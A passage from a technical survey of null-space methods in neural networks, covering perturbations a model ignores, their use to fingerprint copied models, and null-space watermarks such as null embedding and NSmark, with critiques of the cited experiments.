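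Vision transformers avoid the problem because their patches don't overlap. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed the null spaces of several pretrained models in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*. With 32-by-32-pixel patches, ViT-Base has 2,304 null dimensions per patch. With 16-by-16 patches, the smaller ViT-Tiny has 576, ViT-Small has 384, and ViT-Large has none. ViT-Base has two at that patch size because its square matrix is not quite full rank.

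### Noise learned for a whole transformer

A first-layer method misses perturbations that the first layer passes on and later layers cancel. Liu and colleagues search for these directly. They add noise to the vectors that the first layer produces for each patch, not to the pixels, and use gradient descent to find noise that barely affects the final scores. If u stands for the patch vectors of an image and g(u) for the scores that the rest of the network computes from them, they minimise

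L(v) = average of ‖g(u + v) - g(u)‖ - λ log ‖v‖

over many images. The first term penalises changes to the scores. The second rewards longer noise, since otherwise the search would simply return v = 0, and a larger λ gives longer noise. The same v has to work for all the images.

They tried this on ViT-Small and ViT-Base with 32 by 32 patches, learning the noise from about 9,500 images in ten classes and testing it on about 4,000 others. Noise vectors of various lengths had little effect on the predictions. Shuffling the entries of a noise vector, which keeps its length but changes its direction, made the predictions much worse, so the small effect depended on the noise's direction and not only on its length.

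For both models, the first layer can produce any set of patch vectors, because its matrix has full row rank. An examiner could therefore convert the noise into a change to the pixels, though some pixel values might fall outside the allowed range.

Liu and colleagues call noise ε-approximate if it changes the predicted probabilities by no more than ε on average. (This ε is a tolerance, unlike Chen and colleagues' ε, which is a perturbation size.) They mostly use ε = 0.03, and their algorithm applies it to the squared length of the change. Predictions for 1.5% of the images could therefore switch from complete confidence in one class to complete confidence in another, provided the rest didn't change. So the guarantee covers the average over the images used for the search and provides little assurance about any particular one.

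They also prove that a self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different patches, can have an exact null space under certain conditions. Each of the layer's heads depends on only some directions of its input. If these directions overlap enough across heads, there is at least one other direction that can be added to the patch vectors without changing any head's output. But a skip connection still carries the added direction past the attention layer to the next layer, so the proof doesn't show that the whole encoder ignores it. The same limitation applies to Wang and colleagues' method for text models, which uses directions that the first attention block ignores.

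Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to make the networks more robust by training them on this noise. In each of 20 rounds, they started with large random noise and adjusted it until it met the tolerance, then trained the network for 40 steps to classify images correctly with and without the noise. The procedure took about as long as eight ordinary passes through the ImageNet training data, mostly because of the search for noise. ViT-Small's accuracy on clean images rose from 74.2% to 77.5%, and ViT-Base's from 77.7% to 81.4%.

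The next table compares the original ViT-Small with versions trained on random noise and on learned noise, both at ε = 0.03. FGSM is a simple adversarial attack, and DamageNet is a set of ready-made adversarial images. ImageNet-R contains artistic renderings, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-C contains images with faults such as blur and fog.

| Test | Original | Random noise | Learned noise |
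|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, accuracy (%) | 13.8 | 23.2 | 26.0 |
| DamageNet, accuracy (%) | 29.8 | 29.6 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet-R, accuracy (%) | 34.7 | 35.1 | 41.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy (%) | 14.3 | 14.8 | 25.7 |
| ImageNet-C, error score (lower is better) | 71.1 | 54.7 | 56.0 |

Random noise accounts for most of the gain against FGSM and does slightly better than learned noise on ImageNet-C, but only learned noise helps much with sketches and renderings. Training on adversarial examples protected ViT-Small better against FGSM, with about 39% accuracy. On a ViT-Base model that already had strong adversarial training, learned noise raised the average score only from 43.4 to 43.6.

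The training also changed which noise the network ignores. At first, the search struggled to find any noise within the tolerance, but as training went on it always succeeded, and the noise it found grew larger. Liu and colleagues say that this "informally suggests" a growing approximate null space. The network now tolerates more noise in the directions the search finds, but this doesn't show whether the number of such directions has grown. The result matters for recognising a model because less than one pass through the training data can change the perturbations that a network nearly ignores.

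### Exact invariance at a single input

A perturbation that only has to work for one input can be exact even when the first layer has no null space. Bradshaw develops this idea for groups of transformations, such as the rotations of a molecule. A group is a set of transformations that includes the inverse of each member and the combination of any two. Its dimension is the number of parameters needed to specify a member, which is three for rotations in space and six for rotations combined with shifts.

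The null fibre of a model f at an input x is the set of transformations g in a group G for which f(g⁻¹x) = f(x). The stabiliser is the set of transformations that satisfy this equation for every x, so it is the intersection of all the null fibres. If a model's output depends only on a point's distance from the origin, the stabiliser contains every rotation. If a model has no such symmetry, the stabiliser usually contains only the identity transformation.

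The null fibres are usually larger. Keeping m outputs unchanged imposes m equations on the parameters of g, and each independent equation removes one dimension. Near the identity transformation, the null fibre therefore has dimension dim G - m, provided that small transformations can move the m outputs independently. This is normally true if dim G is at least m. For rotations and a model with a single output, the dimension is 3 - 1 = 2.

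Adding vectors to an image also gives a group of transformations, whose dimension is the number of pixel values. ResNet-50 turns 150,528 values into 1,000 scores, so for a typical image, about 149,528 dimensions of perturbations leave every score exactly the same. These perturbations, called the null fibre, form a curved surface that is different for each image, so the first layer's weights don't reveal it. The dimension count contradicts Bradshaw's claim that the null fibre of a ReLU network is the null space of its first matrix for every input. In Li and Short's digit classifier, the null space of the first matrix has 752 dimensions, while the null fibres typically have 784 - 10 = 774.

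To find a member of a null fibre, Bradshaw first computes the gradient of the output, which shows how fast the output changes with each parameter of the transformation. This takes one backward pass, as in training. A small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the output nearly unchanged, with an error that grows with the square of the step. Newton's method then removes the error. Each iteration measures how far the output is from its original value, recomputes the gradient J and moves the parameters by -(error) × J/‖J‖². This is the shortest step that would cancel the error if the model were linear. If the error doesn't shrink, the algorithm halves the step and tries again.

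Take a model with the output a² + b and the input (1, 1), where the output is 2. The gradient there is (2, 1), so we add the perpendicular vector (0.5, -1) to the input. This gives (1.5, 0), where the output is 2.25, an error of 0.25. The gradient at this point is (3, 1), so the correction is -0.25 × (3, 1)/10 = (-0.075, -0.025). It moves the input to (1.425, -0.025), where the output is 2.0056. A second correction reduces the error to about 0.000003. Each correction roughly squares the error, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles.

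Bradshaw estimates that one search takes three to five iterations, each with a forward and a backward pass, or roughly ten model evaluations. The reported experiment, on a network that predicts a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms, needed more. Finding 100 rotations took 2,935 passes, about 29 per rotation. The median error was below 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts, whereas the best of 10,000 random rotations changed the prediction by 0.19 electronvolts.

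The estimate of ten evaluations is for a model with one output. A classifier has a score for each class, and keeping m scores exactly unchanged requires computing m gradients at every iteration. The group must also have more than m dimensions to guarantee a perturbation that preserves all m scores. Rotations normally can't preserve ten scores, and neither can the six-dimensional group of Möbius transformations that Bradshaw uses to distort images painted on a sphere.

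The alternative is to preserve a single number, such as the difference between two scores, and let the others change. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Bradshaw's transformations preserved the order of the scores for 1 and 2 in 95.5% of cases, compared with 62.5% for random transformations. When all ten classes were considered, only 28% of the digits kept their original label. Someone who knows which two scores to compare can therefore still tell a 1 from a 2, but the network's ordinary answer is usually wrong. For 3 and 8, which are easier to confuse, the transformations preserved the order in 80% of cases.

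The transformations for these digits came from a table instead of the Newton search. Bradshaw had computed the table in advance for 200 reference digits, and each new digit received the transformation of its nearest reference. Such a table lets someone disguise an input without access to the model, but it works only if the references lie close to the new inputs. It failed with 500 reference molecules, where the median error was 314 electronvolts.

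### Choosing a method

The main choice is between one perturbation for many inputs and a new one for each input. The table includes the exact null space for comparison.

| Method | Effect on the output | Inputs it works for | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer null space | None | All | First-layer weights | One matrix decomposition |
| Least harmful perturbation | Small, in proportion to its size | All | First-layer weights | Repeated runs of the first layer |
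| Low-sensitivity subspace | Small; first-layer change at most τ times the length | All | First-layer weights | Decomposition of the whole-image operator |
| Learned noise | Small on average | Images like those in the search | Gradients through the network, and sample images | Up to thousands of training steps |
| Null fibre | None on the chosen outputs | One | Gradients through the network | Tens of passes per input for one output |

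For a dense first layer or a transformer with large patches, the exact null space is the obvious choice. For an ordinary ResNet, a probe that has to work on many images needs the least harmful perturbation or a low-sensitivity subspace of the whole-image operator. A null fibre suits someone who wants to disguise one particular input and can compute gradients. If the group is small, they may not need to compute them. For rotations, trying a tiny turn about each of the three axes gives a good estimate of the gradient and takes three extra queries per iteration.

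## Identifying a model by the perturbations it ignores

The owner of a model can use its null perturbations to test whether a suspect service runs a copy. They add the perturbations to ordinary images, send the altered images to the service and see whether the answers change. If the answers stay the same, the service's model probably shares the original's first layer. This doesn't prove that the whole model was copied, which is usually what the owner wants to show.

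### The test step by step

A full test has six steps:

1. Compute the null directions of the original first-layer operator, including any resizing or pixel scaling that the service documents.
2. Discard the directions that other models ignore too.
3. Combine the remaining directions into perturbations, and scale each one up as far as the pixel range of an ordinary image allows.
4. Send the service the plain image, the image with the null perturbation, and the image with a control perturbation of the same length that the original model doesn't ignore.
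5. Measure how much each perturbation changes the answer, and repeat with other images and perturbations.
6. Run the same probes on unrelated models, and set the threshold for a match so that those models fail.

In the three-pixel example, the original model W has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and maps v = (1, -1, 1) to zero. Suppose an unrelated model has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and both models classify an image as "bright" when their two layer outputs sum to more than 2.2. Adding tv to an image changes the unrelated model's layer output by (2t, 0) but doesn't change W's. For x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), t must be between -0.2 and 0.1 to keep the pixels in range.

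| Image sent | Original model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2.1, dark | 2.5, bright |
| x + 0.1v | 2.1, dark | 2.7, bright |
| x - 0.2v | 2.1, dark | 2.1, dark |

The owner can use either probe to show that the second model is not a copy if the service returns the totals, but needs the larger probe if it returns only labels.

Without the control, a service that answers "dark" to everything would also pass. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of x is a change of the same length as adding 0.1v, but it raises the original model's total to 2.5 and changes its answer to "bright". A copy's output should change under the control but not under the null perturbation. With numerical scores, the owner can divide the change from the null perturbation by the change from the control. The ratio should be near 0 for a copy and roughly 1 for an unrelated model, even if that model is unusually insensitive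 to noise.

### Directions that several models ignore

For two models, *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* handles shared directions by sampling only perturbations outside the intersection of the two harmless spaces. Taken literally, this rule excludes almost nothing, because a random null vector almost never falls exactly inside the intersection. Even a perturbation that is 99.9% shared and 0.1% private lies outside it.

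The difference matters when the overlap is large. Li and Short's digit network shares at least 720 of its 752 null dimensions with any network of the same shape. On average, at least about 96% of the squared length of a random null perturbation is in the shared part, which the other network also ignores. The owner should subtract the shared part instead, which leaves at most 32 useful dimensions. To find the shared part, they can stack the two first-layer matrices on top of each other and compute the null space of the result.

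The owner can do better still by choosing the null directions that other models respond to most. If the columns of U span the original model's null space and B is another model's first-layer operator, the singular value decomposition of BU ranks directions in that null space by how strongly the other model responds to them. The owner won't have the suspect's B, so they have to use public models as stand-ins and hope that an unrelated suspect would respond similarly.

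Training on the same data can also make networks ignore the same directions. If the software stores black as zero, the training data never changes the weights attached to a pixel that is black in every training image. Many training procedures shrink all weights slightly at every step, so networks trained this way on the same images all end up with those weights near zero. Perturbing such pixels would therefore test which dataset a model was trained on rather than identify the model itself.

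### How many probes are enough

Suppose the service returns only labels and an unrelated model keeps its label on 30% of the probes. If the probes are independent, the chance that it keeps its label on ten in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. In general, a model that passes each probe with probability q passes all n probes with probability qⁿ. To bring that chance below one in a million, the owner needs 12 probes if q is 30% and 51 if q is 76%.

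A true copy can also fail a probe, for example because rounding the pixels pushes an image across a decision boundary. If a copy passes each probe 99% of the time, it passes all ten only 90% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the copy's chance of passing the test to 99.6%, but it also raises the unrelated model's chance to about 1 in 7,000.

These figures depend on the probes being independent, which is doubtful. Adding v to any image changes an unrelated model's first-layer output by the same vector, Bv. If Bv is small, the model will probably pass on all ten images for the same reason, so testing ten images with one perturbation provides little more evidence than one test. Testing one image with ten perturbations is similarly weak, because the image may be so easy to classify that none of them changes its label. The owner should therefore vary both the images and the perturbations.

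Even then, some models are more tolerant of noise than others. Suppose 90% of unrelated models keep their label on 25% of probes, and the other 10% keep it on 75%. The average is still 30%, but the chance that a randomly chosen unrelated model passes all ten probes is about 0.6%, nearly a thousand times higher than 6 in a million. Almost all of these false matches come from the tolerant models. The control perturbation would expose many of them, because they also keep their label when the original model's label would change.

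Testing more unrelated models lowers the upper bound on the false-match rate, but slowly. If 100 of them all fail to match, the owner can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Supporting a rate of 6 in a million this way would take about 500,000 models, so in practice any such figure rests on the assumption of independence. The set should include models with the same design and training data as the original, since these are the most likely to match by accident.

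### Scores, rounded scores and labels

If the service returns full numerical scores, a few probes can be enough. A copy's scores change only by rounding error, while an unrelated model's scores normally change visibly. The owner should first send the same plain image twice, because some services give slightly different scores each time, and the test can't detect changes smaller than that difference.

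Rounding can hide the effect of a perturbation. If a classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class, it may return 1.00 for that class and 0.00 for the others with and without the perturbation, even if its raw scores changed a lot. Images for which the original model gives several classes similar probabilities work better, because a small change in the raw scores then moves the probabilities more. But the perturbation can also change a copy's output just enough to push a probability across a rounding boundary, so the owner should accept a difference of one in the last digit.

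A label gives the least information, because many different scores produce the same label. Null probes can still be more useful than ordinary images when only labels are available. Two unrelated classifiers that agree on 95% of ordinary images will agree on ten in a row about 60% of the time, so ten images often fail to tell them apart. Adding a large null perturbation to an image can change the label an unrelated model gives it, and ordinary images never provide this evidence.

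### Chen's two networks

In *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen's group took one harmless perturbation from a ResNet-18 and one from a ResNet-50 and added each to several images. Each perturbation left its own network's outputs unchanged but significantly changed the other's. The evidence is a single figure. The group gave no error rates or threshold and did not test a third model or a modified copy of either network. *Seeing is not always believing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the same work, concludes only that harmless perturbations "can potentially serve as model fingerprints".

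The unchanged outputs follow from the algebra, so the experiment's only finding is that the other network's outputs changed. That is not surprising for networks with different designs. Chen and colleagues presumably used their altered ResNets with the narrow first layer here too. The null spaces of two such networks are so small that they normally have no direction in common, so shared directions would hardly have been a problem.

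### Bradshaw's experiments

Bradshaw proposes a different test, based on the null fibre instead of the first layer. A verifier picks an input x and computes the model's output. A prover who claims to have the model must transform x into a different input x′ that gives the same output. To test a suspect service, the owner can prepare x and x′ with the original model and send both to the service.

To test this, Bradshaw trained two networks to predict the energies of molecules, using the same design and training data and varying only the random starting weights. For each of ten molecules, Bradshaw found 50 rotations that left the first network's prediction almost unchanged. The median change was 1.8 × 10⁻¹² electronvolts for the first network and 401 electronvolts for the second, where these rotations had about as much effect as random ones.

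Bradshaw then simulated the exchange 1,000 times, counting a change below 0.01 electronvolts as a pass. The first network's rotations passed on that network 99.2% of the time and on the second 3.1% of the time. The results were nearly the same with the roles reversed. Rotations failed on the right network when the search hadn't converged. The passes on the wrong network came from rotations so small that they barely changed the input, and requiring a rotation of more than 20 degrees removed them. But all 1,000 runs compared the same two networks, so they give little idea of how often a third network would pass.

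The fingerprint also depends on the networks' imperfect rotational symmetry. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, but Bradshaw deliberately used networks without this symmetry built in. If a network had perfect rotational symmetry, no rotation would change its output, so any rotation would pass the fingerprint test on any such network. Bradshaw acknowledges that the method adds nothing in that case.

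Accurate networks would also be hard to tell apart, even without built-in symmetry. If a network's prediction is within e of the true energy for both x and x′, the two predictions differ by at most 2e. A network with an error of 0.005 electronvolts in every orientation would therefore pass Bradshaw's test with any other network's rotations. The two networks in the experiment were far less accurate, with test errors of about 336 and 338 electronvolts.

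If the prediction changes smoothly, a prover who can query the model can pass the test without computing gradients. They can find one rotation that raises the prediction and another that lowers it, then repeatedly halve the path between them. About 16 halvings reduce an error of 400 electronvolts to less than 0.01. Bradshaw says that a prover who can't compute gradients would have to try random rotations, and that the number of tries grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance, but this is true only of blind guessing. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the prover can query the model, but not that they have its weights.

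Classifiers are harder to identify. Bradshaw trained two networks on handwritten digits painted on a sphere and looked for transformations that preserved the label one network assigned. In a second version of the test, the transformation had to preserve the difference between two raw scores to within a tolerance.

| What has to stay the same | Passes on the right network | Passes on the other network |
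|---|---|---|
| Label, under rotations | 100% (by selection) | 76% |
| Label, under Möbius transformations | 100% (by selection) | 69% |
| Score difference within 0.1, under rotations | 44.0% | 1.4% |
| Score difference within 1.0, under rotations | 94.1% | 14.7% |

Two networks trained on the same task give most inputs the same label, so a transformation that preserves one network's label usually preserves the other's. Random rotations preserved the label only 11% of the time, so most of the 76% comes from what the networks have in common. At a rate of 76% per probe, and if the probes are independent, the owner needs 51 successes in a row for a false-match rate of one in a million.

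The score difference works much better. Suppose the owner sets a tolerance of 1.0 and requires eight passes out of ten. Assuming the probes are independent, the right network meets this standard 98% of the time and the other network about 7 times in a million. The service can return unrounded probabilities instead of raw scores, because the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities equals the difference between their raw scores. The method fails if the service rounds one of the two probabilities to zero.

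### A "patent" for vision transformers

Liu and colleagues suggest using the null space to "patent" a finished vision transformer, though their proposal is closer to a serial number than to a legal patent. They call the null space a unique property of the weights in certain transformer designs. Unlike watermarking, their method needs no extra steps during training, but they expect it to be useful in fewer situations, and they didn't test it.

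The number of null directions available for probes depends heavily on patch size. ViT-Base has many per patch when patches are 32 by 32 pixels, but only two when they are 16 by 16 and none when they are 8 by 8. With 16 by 16 patches, a 224 by 224 image has 196 patches, so probes can use only 392 of its 150,528 dimensions.

The null space isn't strictly unique either. Multiplying a first-layer matrix by any invertible matrix changes the weights but leaves the null space unchanged. Two transformers trained separately are very unlikely to be related in this way, but two models fine-tuned from the same public one may have identical first layers.

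### The same model or a descendant

A model's owner may want to know whether another model is exactly theirs or whether it descends from theirs. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute of each kind. The first question arose in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a large language model that the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed was an internal Mistral model. An employee of a business partner had leaked it. The second arose later that year, when a team released Llama3-V without properly crediting the model it was derived from, another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The team withdrew Llama3-V after public scrutiny.

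A test of exact identity should not match a model to a copy that has been fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, but a test of descent should. Xu and colleagues want fingerprints that meet the requirements of a test of descent by surviving fine-tuning, the removal of weights and the merging of several models. They also require that unrelated models don't match.

An owner who can see the service's scores can check for an exact copy more simply, by running the original model on some ordinary images and comparing the scores. If they agree to many digits, the models are almost certainly the same, and null perturbations add little. In the three-pixel example, sending x alone is enough to distinguish the models, because the original returns 2.1 and the unrelated one returns 2.5.

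Null perturbations help more when someone has changed the later layers. Suppose a copier keeps W but replaces the final sum with the first output minus the second. The new model returns -0.7 for x instead of the original's 2.1. But it also returns -0.7 for x - 0.2v, so the null probe still detects the copied layer.

The same property makes the probe a poor test of exact identity. If a suspect's first-layer operator B sends every null vector of the original operator A to zero, then every row of B is perpendicular to A's null space and is therefore a linear combination of A's rows. This means that B = MA for some matrix M. A perfect result on a first-layer test can establish only this relationship. It gives no information about the later layers, and B may differ from A. For example, a model whose first layer has the single row (1, 2, 1), the sum of W's rows, would also pass.

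This is a practical problem because developers often start from a public pretrained network and freeze its early layers, so that further training doesn't change them. If a hundred companies built different classifiers from the same network this way, each would pass every other company's first-layer test, because all their first layers would come from that network. Models that combine images and text, like those in the Llama3-V dispute, also often reuse a public image network. If both teams had used the same one, matching first layers would not have shown that either had copied the other.

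If the copier fine-tunes the first layer, an exact test fails, but the size of the change in the layer's output may still reveal the copying. Suppose fine-tuning changes W's first row from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1.02, 0). The probe x - 0.2v then changes the layer's output by 0.004, compared with 0.4 for the unrelated model. In general, if fine-tuning changes A by ΔA, a null perturbation v changes the output by ΔA·v, which is small when the weights have changed only a little. An owner could treat an unusually small change as a sign that a model was derived from theirs. Neither Chen's group nor Bradshaw tested a fine-tuned copy, so we don't know from their results how much fine-tuning the method can tolerate, or whether it would work after a deliberate attempt to remove the fingerprint.

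Bradshaw's null fibres depend on every layer, so they should usually tell apart models that share only a frozen first layer, but fine-tuning should also disturb them more easily. In the molecule experiment, changes were mostly below 10⁻⁹ electronvolts on the right network and mostly above 10 electronvolts on the wrong one, so any threshold in between separates the two. Changes on a fine-tuned copy could fall anywhere in that gap, and the choice of threshold would then decide whether it counted as the same model. A lightly fine-tuned copy is a harder case than two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, which Bradshaw calls the hardest.

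Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that harmless perturbations "faithfully reflect the model's changes" and can be used to track changes in closed-source models. This is true only of changes that alter the null space of the layer from which the perturbations were computed. If a company retrains everything except the first layer, perturbations computed from that layer will still leave the model's output unchanged, even if the model answers most questions differently than before.

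Tracking also requires the weights of an earlier version, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. The company has them but already knows what it changed. The method could suit an auditor who received the weights of an approved version and wants to check that the public service still uses that version's first layer. Anyone else can save a closed model's scores on a fixed set of images and send the images again later, which can reveal a change in any layer.

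## Building a null-space watermark into a model

A model's owner can also deliberately add a watermark, instead of relying on what the finished network happens to ignore. The null space used may be that of the first layer, but it can also describe patterns that a classifier learns to ignore, outputs of a language model that cancel when added in the right proportions, or changes to the weights that don't affect ordinary text.

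### Teaching a classifier to ignore a pattern

Li and colleagues designed a watermark called null embedding to stop a pirate from adding a second mark and claiming the model. The owner picks a small block of the image, 6 by 6 pixels in most of their tests, and sets each pixel in it to 2,000 or -2,000. Normal pixel values run from 0 to 1. From the start of training, the network has to learn to classify every image correctly with or without the block. If x ⊕ [p, λ] stands for the image x with the pattern p written over it at the values λ and -λ, the condition is

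F(x ⊕ [p, λ]) = F(x) = y for every image x,

where F(x) is the network's answer and y is the correct label. This is weaker than the condition for a harmless perturbation. The scores may change as long as the label doesn't, and the network has to ignore the pattern only at one strength.

The pattern comes from a digital signature. The owner uses a private key to sign a string containing their name and the time. Hash functions then turn the signature into the pattern's 36 bits, its position and one of the network's classes. Anyone with the public key can check the signature and regenerate the pattern. Because the hash functions are practically impossible to reverse, a pirate can't work back from the pattern to a signature that would produce it.

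Some networks naturally ignore parts of an image, so ignoring the pattern is weak evidence on its own. Li and colleagues therefore add a second behaviour, which they call the true embedding. When the owner inverts the pattern, swapping 2,000 and -2,000, the network has to answer with the class from the signature, whatever the image shows. Training minimises

ℓ(x, y) + α·ℓ(x ⊕ [inv(p), λ], y_W) + β·ℓ(x ⊕ [p, λ], y),

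where ℓ is the classification error, y_W is the class from the signature, and α and β set the weight of the two extra tasks. To verify the mark, a trusted authority measures how often the network shows each behaviour and accepts the claim if the lower rate exceeds 80%.

The true embedding requires the first layer to respond to the pattern, so a later step has to discard it. An image with the pattern and the same image with the inverse differ by 2λ times a fixed vector, which has 1 for each white pixel, -1 for each black one and 0 elsewhere. If that vector were in the first layer's null space, the network would give both images the same output, but it must classify them differently. A ReLU can discard the pattern if the pattern gives a unit a large negative input, because the unit then outputs zero. The inverse gives the same unit a large positive input, which can activate the chosen class.

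Li and colleagues tested small networks on six tasks, including digits, faces, traffic signs and speech. Accuracy fell most on CIFAR-10, from 87.6% to 85.6%, and on two tasks the marked networks did slightly better than the unmarked ones. Marked networks reached at least 95% of the unmarked networks' accuracy with at most 15% more training time. No unmarked network passed verification for any of 1,000 random watermarks. Marked networks passed by only a small margin on CIFAR-10, where their average verification score was 84.1%, because a network that misclassifies ordinary images will also misclassify many of them with the pattern.

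The owner must choose the watermark before training, and changing it requires retraining from scratch. Verification also requires a service that accepts unclipped input values, because clipping would turn the block black and white.

### Why a second pattern is hard to add

Earlier watermarks did little to stop pirates from adding their own. Li and colleagues gave a pirate 5,000 training images and at most ten passes to fine-tune networks marked with two older methods. On all four tasks, the pirate's mark worked at least 93% of the time, and the networks' accuracy fell by at most three percentage points.

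They then attacked null embedding in the same way, trying 50 pirate patterns on each of ten marked networks per task. Average accuracy fell to between 11% and 36%, depending on the task, and the pirate's mark worked only 5% to 28% of the time. Accuracy and the mark's success rate were still low after 100 passes.

In their explanation, an older watermark adds a rule alongside those the network uses for ordinary images, so another can be added too, whereas null embedding constrains the ordinary rules themselves. They suppose that each pattern confines training to a different region of possible weights, so a pirate has to make the network unlearn its rules and relearn them. On MNIST, training a network from scratch with a pattern took 100,000 batches of images. Adding a new pattern to a marked network took about ten times as many, even with all the training data. With 1% of the data, a million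 batches recovered only half the accuracy.

Two other results complicate this explanation. First, an owner can put several independent patterns into one network by training them all in from the start. The patterns are therefore compatible, and the difficulty must lie in changing a network that ignores one pattern into one that ignores both. Second, when the attacker used a very small learning rate on MNIST, the network kept 91% to 95% of its accuracy and the owner's mark still worked 85% to 94% of the time, but the attacker's mark worked only 13% to 19% of the time. Some of the collapse in the main test may therefore come from the enormous pixel values, which can cause very large weight updates. The experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to add a second pattern, but there is no proof that every method would fail.

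### Changing the shape of the pattern

In *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN) Watermarking* (2025), Altınay, İşler and Erkin tried to reduce the loss of accuracy. They dropped the true embedding and arranged about the same number of pixels in other shapes, hoping to cover less of the object in the picture. The table gives averages over five training runs. The verification score is the share of patterned images that the network classifies correctly.

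| Pattern | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 verification (%) | MNIST verification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.91 ± 0.19 | 12.14 | 95.15 |
| Square (original) | 82.44 ± 0.39 | 96.67 | 99.60 |
| Triangle | 82.79 ± 0.17 | 99.44 | 99.99 |
| Circle | 83.01 ± 0.27 | 95.50 | 99.62 |
| Top and left edges | 82.60 ± 0.30 | 99.50 | 99.98 |
| Random pixels | 82.61 ± 0.20 | 66.48 | 99.17 |

Altınay and colleagues prefer the triangle, which combines 82.79% accuracy with a high verification score. Its advantage over the square is 0.35 points, less than the square's standard deviation, so five runs are not enough to establish that the shape matters.

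Altınay and colleagues also conclude that the true embedding is unnecessary, which is doubtful for MNIST. Unmarked networks already scored 95.15% there, with a standard deviation of 4.37 points, so one could easily pass the proposed threshold of 99%. The pattern may have been too mild, because they compare its value of 2,000 with a pixel range of 0 to 255, which makes the block about eight times as bright as white instead of 2,000 times. They report no piracy attack on the new shapes and leave fine-tuning for future work.

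### The linear attack on language-model watermarks

Language models are often the first stage of another system. BERT, for example, turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers, and a company can add a small network that turns this vector into a label such as "spam". Several watermarking methods train the language model to produce a recognisable vector when the text contains a secret trigger. *NSMARK* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that scrambles these watermarks without any training.

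The attacker multiplies every output vector h by an invertible matrix Q and replaces the next layer's weights M with MQ⁻¹. The next layer then computes MQ⁻¹Qh = Mh, so the final answers stay the same, but anyone who checks for the watermark finds Qh instead of h. A suitable Q is easy to find because a random matrix is almost certain to be invertible. Zhao and colleagues tried the attack on EmbMarker, a watermark for services that sell such vectors. On four datasets, the attack brought the measured similarity differences close to those of unmarked models. Accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.4 points, although in theory it should not change.

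The attack can't change which weighted sums of the model's outputs equal zero. Suppose the owner sends the model a fixed list of m texts and makes the output vectors the columns of a matrix A. A vector v is in the null space of A if the columns, weighted by the entries of v, add up to zero. The attack changes A to QA. If Av = 0, then QAv = 0, and if QAv = 0, multiplying by Q⁻¹ gives Av = 0, so A and QA have the same null space.

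For example, suppose three texts produce the outputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first minus the second plus the third is zero, so (1, -1, 1) is in the null space. If Q has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the outputs become (2, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 1). They look unrelated to the old ones, but the first minus the second plus the third is still zero.

The argument holds only for multiplication on the left, which mixes the features within each output. Multiplying A on the right by an invertible matrix R would mix the outputs of different texts and change the null space to R⁻¹ times the original. An attacker has no simple way to mix outputs this way if the owner chooses the texts and sends them one at a time.

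### How NSmark embeds and checks a mark

NSmark, the watermark that Zhao and colleagues built on this result, also starts with a signature. The owner signs a message that names them, which gives 256 bits. The signature determines a trigger word and, through repeated hashing, selects 1,500 sentences from a public collection. The owner then repeats the 256 bits three times and multiplies them by a pseudorandom sequence of 1s and -1s, so that the message can survive damage to some of the 768 resulting bits.

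To embed the mark, the owner keeps a frozen copy of the language model, then alternates between training the model itself and training an extractor, a small network that takes the model's output vectors as input. The extractor should return the 768 bits when a text contains the trigger, and something unlike them for texts without the trigger and for any output of the frozen copy. The language model's training objective also includes its original task, to preserve its abilities. Finally, the owner runs the marked model on the 1,500 sentences with the trigger inserted, computes the null space N of the outputs, and gives the signature, the extractor and N to a certification authority.

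The authority calculates two scores for a suspect model. The extraction rate is the share of the 256 bits that the extractor recovers, taking a majority vote over the three copies. An unrelated model scores near 0 instead of 50%, because the decoder counts values far from 1 and -1 as failures. The second score measures how badly the suspect's outputs fit the stored null space:

NSMD(A, N) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ √|Hᵢⱼ|, with H = AN.

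Here n is the length of an output vector. The authority first scales the rows of A and the columns of N to length 1. A perfect match scores 0. The square root enlarges small mismatches, which widens the gap between a match and a near miss. The authority accepts the claim if the extraction rate exceeds 60% or, failing that, if the null-space score is below 43.

Zhao and colleagues calculate that an unrelated model should score above 27.48, but they mistakenly use 0.018 as the variance of the cosine of the angle between random directions in 768 dimensions. The correct variance is 1/768, or about 0.0013. If the rows of an unrelated model's matrix pointed in random directions, the score would be about 97. Measured scores for unmarked models were somewhat lower. The threshold of 43 is therefore based on measurements rather than a theorem.

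The next table gives the ranges for BERT and three similar models. The fine-tuning rows cover five text-classification tasks.

| Model tested | Bits recovered | Null-space score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0–3% | 61–88 |
| Marked | 100% | Below 0.00001 |
| Marked, after the linear attack | 0–27% | 0.04–0.07 |
| Marked, after fine-tuning | 72–100% | 22–50 |
| Marked, after the linear attack and fine-tuning | 0–47% | 12–47 |

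The linear attack defeats the first score and barely changes the second, as the algebra predicts. Fine-tuning does roughly the opposite. Combining them damages both scores, but 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task still passed on the null-space score. The exception was RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, with 47% of the bits and a score of 47.4.

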